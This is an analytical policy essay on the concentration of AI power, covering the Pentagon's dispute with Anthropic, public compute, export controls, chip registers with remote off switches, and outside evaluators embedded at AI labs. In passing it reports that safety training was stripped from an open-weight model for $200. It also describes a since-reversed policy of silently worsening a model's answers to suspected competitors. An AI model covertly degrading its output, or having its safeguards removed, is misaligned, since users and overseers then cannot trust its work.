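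There is also a practical argument that a commander needs to know beforehand what a tool will do. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone them for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, since officers might need an answer within minutes. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer also told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

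In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of this case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that courts should review national security claims and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier that stays in a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses. Someone who objects less than Hegseth to Anthropic's limits might still agree, because another company could reserve the right to stop a war it opposed or to favour one party's president over another's.

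These arguments justify the Pentagon buying from another supplier, but not stopping unrelated companies from dealing with Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Lin's order left it free to do so. The arguments also don't settle which uses count as "lawful". If the law has a gap, a promise to use AI only lawfully doesn't prevent uses that fall within it.

### Why a contract is a poor substitute for a law

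Anthropic's contract was a weak safeguard even while the Pentagon accepted it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits on the use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. This arrangement protected the Pentagon from interference by Anthropic, but it also prevented Anthropic from noticing a breach.

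A supplier's contract also binds only its own customers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. An agency could also run an open-weight model, whose developer may set no limits or be unable to enforce them.

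Competition between AI developers protects the public from a company that wants to seize power, but it makes a company's refusal less useful against a government, which needs only one willing supplier. Suppose that five companies offer models good enough for mass surveillance, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing to allow it. The chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Punishing the first company to refuse lowers that chance further.

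A law could bind every supplier and agency, including agencies that build their own models. It could require a warrant before officials combine records on a citizen, have inspectors read the search logs, and let people sue. Voters could also change the law. Amodei's January 2026 essay called for firm limits on the abuse of AI by democracies, so Anthropic's position does not require companies to make the rules permanently.

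Legislation takes time. In April 2024, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. By contrast, Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude applied from the first day. A contract can therefore help while legislators decide, as long as the government cannot ruin a company for insisting on one.

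### Who each check depended on

Lin's first order gave Anthropic its fastest protection, and the government obeyed it without seeking an emergency suspension. That protection depended heavily on which court heard the case. If Congress had sent disputes under both laws to the D.C. Circuit, the wider measures might have stayed in force from March, since that court refused even a temporary pause. The final rulings took 171 days in San Francisco and 200 in Washington, which is quick for litigation but long enough for a small supplier to lose its customers. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

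The Pentagon obeyed the August ruling less fully than it appeared to, because the second designation gave it another legal ground for the same exclusion. Michael announced a week later that Anthropic was still a designated risk "for the Defense Industrial Base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Officials who lose in court can therefore keep most of a policy's effect if they have a second legal power to support it.

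The court records list briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. But only a company that had already refused could bring these lawsuits, and it needed enough money to risk losing the government as a customer.

In the records cases, unions, state governments and taxpayers' groups sued separately before different judges, so one defeat did not end the matter. Judges issued the orders protecting medical records and tax addresses after the Supreme Court had restored DOGE's access to Social Security files. However, most of these plaintiffs needed to know that officials were sharing the data before they could sue. The Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, complained in August 2025 that DOGE staff had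 copied the records of more than 300 million people to a poorly supervised server. He resigned within days, saying that the agency had made it impossible for him to do his job.

The San Francisco court and the D.C. Circuit ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that objects to the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. They did not decide whether the government may use AI this way, so even if Anthropic wins its appeal, another company could provide the service.

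## Whether to spread computing power out or put checks on those who hold it

Having many AI developers makes it harder for one of them to seize power, but easier for a government to replace one that refuses its demands. People who think concentrated AI power is dangerous therefore disagree about the remedy. Some want to spread chips and models among many owners. Others expect a few organisations to keep the most capable systems and want stronger checks on those organisations.

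Economics makes it difficult to spread computing power out. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) suggests that concentration of power could be the "default path" because AI systems keep getting larger, whereas the computers of the 1970s became smaller and reached more owners.

### Arguments for more owners

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that today's leaders in AI owe their position to the data, cloud services and customers they already had. Newer AI companies have to rent the older ones' servers and reach users through their products, which is why OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser. Shared dependence is also a security risk, because a failure at one cloud company could interrupt banks, hospitals and schools at once.

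The institute doubts that public spending on AI benefits anyone but the same companies. It would break up large firms, ban the most harmful uses and stop the industry from evaluating itself. Its main hope is organised labour, because workers can bargain over how their employers use AI. Workers have that bargaining power only while employers need them, so this approach would fail in the fully automated economy that Garfinkel describes.

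A common objection to sharing computing power is that it would weaken the United States in its race with China. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) argues the opposite in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. She thinks that America can beat China at building the best models but not at centralisation, which has no domestic downside for an authoritarian government. A democracy's advantage is its many independent institutions, which China could not copy without losing control. However, Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so an authoritarian state can tolerate one kind of openness when it helps its industry. Stanger's argument therefore supports broad freedom to criticise and correct AI systems more strongly than broad freedom to download them.

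Stanger wants public libraries and other civic bodies to run small AI systems called Kami, an idea from Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. A county historical society might keep one for its deeds, newspapers and oral histories. Each answer would cite the box and folder it came from, and a resident could correct a misdated photograph. The Kami would have a fixed compute limit, and the society would shut it down after three years unless its board renewed it. Users of any AI service would also be able to take their past conversations to a competitor, as they can now take a phone number to a new carrier.

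In *Balance of power* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that two things used to limit the growth of large organisations. They became hard to coordinate as they grew, and rivals learned to copy what they did. AI makes coordination easier, and a company that rents out its model without releasing it is harder to copy. Buterin wants governments to push companies to share their technology, for instance with a tax that falls as they share more. He also wants programmers to build tools that work with a dominant platform without its owner's permission.

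If computing power is spread among many owners, somebody still has to set rules for them. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that coordinates local bodies, sets their boundaries and steps in when things go wrong. Flock's camera network, which has thousands of owners, has no such framework.

### What public money could buy

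Governments can also pay for chips that researchers outside the big companies could not afford. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He objects to companies deciding what others may study, and cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers to users who appeared to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained.

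Public spending plans are small compared with private spending. Stanger gives an estimate of $700 billion for hyperscalers' spending on new infrastructure in 2026. The table assumes that the European Union spends its fund over five years.

| Plan | Total | Per year | For every $100 hyperscalers spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research resource, as a federal task force proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | $0.4 billion | $0.06 |
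| EU fund for AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion (about $23 billion) | $4.6 billion | $0.66 |
| Stanger's full network of civic AI systems | $50–75 billion over five years | $10–15 billion | $1.40–2.10 |

The US pilot began in January 2024, partly with computing time donated by Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Stanger sees such gifts as a reason not to put universities in charge of AI rules, since universities increasingly depend on the companies they would have to restrain.

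The European Commission announced its fund in February 2025. It would help pay for up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies and governments would jointly finance the sites. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, the five sites together would have about a quarter of the computing power that Google owned at the end of 2025.

That is too little computing power to compete with Google but plenty for checking other people's models. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, one site could repeat that training run in about six days. Universities and courts could use such a site to reproduce older models and test published ones. Much would depend on who allocated the computing time, because a government could refuse it to its critics.

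### Local machines under distant control

Tang warned in an interview with the AI Now Institute that a country with its own servers but no control over the models has only distributed the terminals of a central authority. Tang added that local servers may make matters worse, because a distant authority needs machines close to people to collect data in real time.

A distant company can control a home computer too. Stanger describes a chip that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in May 2026, which lets a laptop run a model with 120 billion weights. If the vendor sets the AI agent's permissions and can change them later, it still controls what the agent can do on hardware the user owns.

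Countries have even fewer ways than users to stop depending on an AI provider. Fortune (2026) published an argument that no competition law protects countries that depend on foreign AI infrastructure. Prompts in languages other than English also use more tokens, so speakers of those languages pay more for the same answer. Tang proposes that each country control how its models behave as well as where they run. Open weights make that possible for a country with enough skilled people.

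### Capabilities too dangerous to share

Open weights are harder to defend if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose that N people can use such a model, a share m of them would try, and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding. The expected number of attacks is

N × m × s

If one in ten million users attempted an attack, and each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a billion users would produce one successful attack on average. Limiting access to a million people would cut the expected number to 0.001.

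Nobody can limit access to a model once its weights are public, and the refusals that developers train into it are easy to remove. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to only about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but she objects that one company made the decision alone.

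Buterin would rather lower s, the chance that an attack succeeds. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters against airborne disease and software that is harder to hack. He calls this "d/acc", where the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. In the example, defences that made success ten times less likely would cut the expected number of successful attacks to 0.1, without anybody deciding who may use the model. But such defences take years to install, and Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that attackers may have a strong advantage in severe biological risks.

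Stanger proposes tiers of access, in which people who want the most dangerous capabilities would have to prove their identity and location, and everything else would stay open. This is hard to combine with running models on one's own machine, because anyone who downloads a model can remove an identity check as easily as they can remove the model's refusals. The most dangerous tier would have to stay on servers that users don't control, so even Stanger's plan needs a few trusted holders.

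### A lead for democracies, with limits

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that democracies should keep control of the most powerful AI. He compares a country whose AI is three years behind its rival's to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. He therefore proposes that democracies form a coalition that shares chips and chip-making machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression.

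Amodei does not assume that democracies will behave well. In an earlier essay, which The Decoder summarises, he wrote that they should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The tools he feared were autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that advises on strategy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as calling AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they own large data centres and could use their products to "brainwash" their customers. Amodei and Stanger both cite the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state.

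The June essay proposes checks on both government and AI developers. Autonomous weapons would have to obey courts and legislatures, and police could not use fully autonomous ones at home. Government agencies could no longer buy personal data in bulk. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's, which would spread access without breaking up ownership. Independent examiners would test frontier models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a release only on those grounds.

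Amodei stands to gain from his plan, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and a rich company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one. The plan depends on the checks being in place in time. The United States already has the lead he wants to extend, but the Senate never voted on the 2024 bill to stop agencies buying personal data without a warrant.

### Whether chip controls have worked

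Amodei writes that export controls have contributed greatly to America's lead, but he gives no estimate of their effect. The controls have at least coincided with a shortage of chips in China. In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and the other destinations under the new rules had accounted for 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or up to 13% if smuggled chips are included. Beijing caused part of the fall by discouraging companies from buying some chips that Washington still allowed.

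The effect on the quality of models seems smaller. The best Chinese model was only about three months behind in early December 2026, probably in part because followers can learn from the leaders. If quality depended only on computing power, a developer with a tenth of OpenAI's would be about 20 months behind, since OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years (24 × ln 10 / ln 17). The controls may therefore do more to limit how many copies of a good model China can run than to keep it from having one.

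They also do little for Chinese citizens, since the police can run surveillance software on cheap local hardware. And they give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which Sastry and colleagues warn could eventually create a separate supply chain and reduce the United States' influence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chip production over about ten years and accept somewhat weaker models in the meantime.

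### Chip registers and off switches

Governments that want to limit dangerous training runs at home also have to know where the chips are. Under Plan A, a proposal from the group behind *AI 2027*, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Developers would publish the size of their training runs and other basic facts about them. Eventually, software in the chips would let either the United States or China halt work at any registered data centre, so that neither could secretly break an agreement to slow down.

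Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends rules on AI chips as ordinary regulation. The United States already requires makers and sellers of addictive medicines to register and accept inspections. The chip rules would also not cover phones or laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced several chip rules of its own, including customer identity checks, and hardly anybody complained.

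The comparison with medicines is fair about the paperwork but overlooks how much more power control over chips could give. Closing a tranquilliser factory does not stop a newspaper, a court and an opposition party from working, but if all three came to rely on AI, whoever could halt the chips might be able to stop them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that reports on customers' use of cloud computing could reveal private information, that hackers could attack a remote off switch, and that companies could capture the regulator and turn it against their competitors.

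Astral Codex Ten concedes that governments might adopt only the parts of Plan A that concentrate power. The plan would ban training new open-weight models after 2030 but require developers to publish their research so that others could build comparable models. A government could keep the ban and drop the duty to publish. The plan's designers expect that, if both parts worked, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. All five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 already exceeded that threshold, so a large part of the change would be in the number of countries.

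An off switch that lets a government halt a single data centre also lets it punish a single company, much as the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested an emergency brake that would be harder to abuse. Large AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. One permission would cover every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival without switching off everyone. But any of the three bodies could stop all of the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance of a needless halt that year would be about 3%.

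Sastry and colleagues would also limit what the regulator may know and do. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and using controls on compute only to prevent harms too large to compensate for afterwards. The regulator would be subject to oversight through courts, internal inspectors and public reports. New technology might let data centre operators prove that they had obeyed the rules without revealing anything else about their work.

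The US government has chosen a more secretive approach. According to Stanger, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to some frontier models. The National Security Agency picks the models through a classified process, and officials will not publish the detailed rules. Voters and courts would find it hard to tell whether the government was using the scheme to favour one company over another.

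### Assessors inside the companies

Companies can give outsiders access without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools.

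Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can remove non-public information, but METR may then tell readers that material was removed and whether any finding depends heavily on it.

For its first report under this arrangement, METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

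This is relevant to Hadshar's fear that a small lead could grow. If progress has doubled in speed, a competitor three months behind is missing advances that used to take six months.

The public can see little of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up, which is a reasonable concern because a public guide to faster AI research would worsen the race. But Anthropic also treats information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive, so readers have to trust METR on the subjects that matter most to the balance of power.

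In an earlier exercise that required less trust, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

On 16 November, OpenAI followed Anthropic by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's announcement, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

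Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The eleven-week stay took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work.

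Gyges wrote before the November report, which shows that METR can at least embarrass Anthropic by revealing how much the company removed. But METR still cannot make Anthropic change anything. Stanger gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which received more than $200 million to review the company's decisions about posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking without consulting the board. A law could give assessors a right of entry and let them report the redacted evidence to a court or a legislative committee. If assessors could also examine how a company trained each new version of its models, they would be a real protection against one that secretly trained them to serve its own leaders.

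### Effects on the four balances

Almost every remedy that steadies one balance of power puts some strain on another.

| Remedy | Balance it protects | Balance it may weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up large companies | States and companies | Citizens and the state, because small suppliers find it harder to refuse a government |
| Public compute | States and companies; branches of government, if courts and legislatures get a share | Citizens and the state, if officials deny chips to critics |
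| Civic AI systems and portable data | Citizens and the state; states and companies | Citizens and the state, if any one local body can open shared records to the police |
| Open weights | States and companies; countries | Citizens and the state, because police can use the models too |
| Export controls | Countries, by slowing an authoritarian rival | Countries, because allies depend more on the exporter |
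| A coalition of democracies | Countries | Branches of government, if presidents and ministers control the military AI |
| Chip registers and off switches | States and companies; countries, if rivals can verify an agreement | Citizens and the state; branches of government, if only the executive holds the switch |
| Outside assessors | States and companies | States and companies, if legislators accept voluntary access in place of a law |
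| A right to AI as good as the government's | Citizens and the state | States and companies, because both sides would rely on the same few suppliers |

The remedies also differ in how easily a country can reverse them. A legislature can repeal a register or close a public computing centre, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. That is a reason to try checks before releasing the most dangerous models. Delay is also risky, though, because a company or government that holds such a model alone could use the time to escape the checks.
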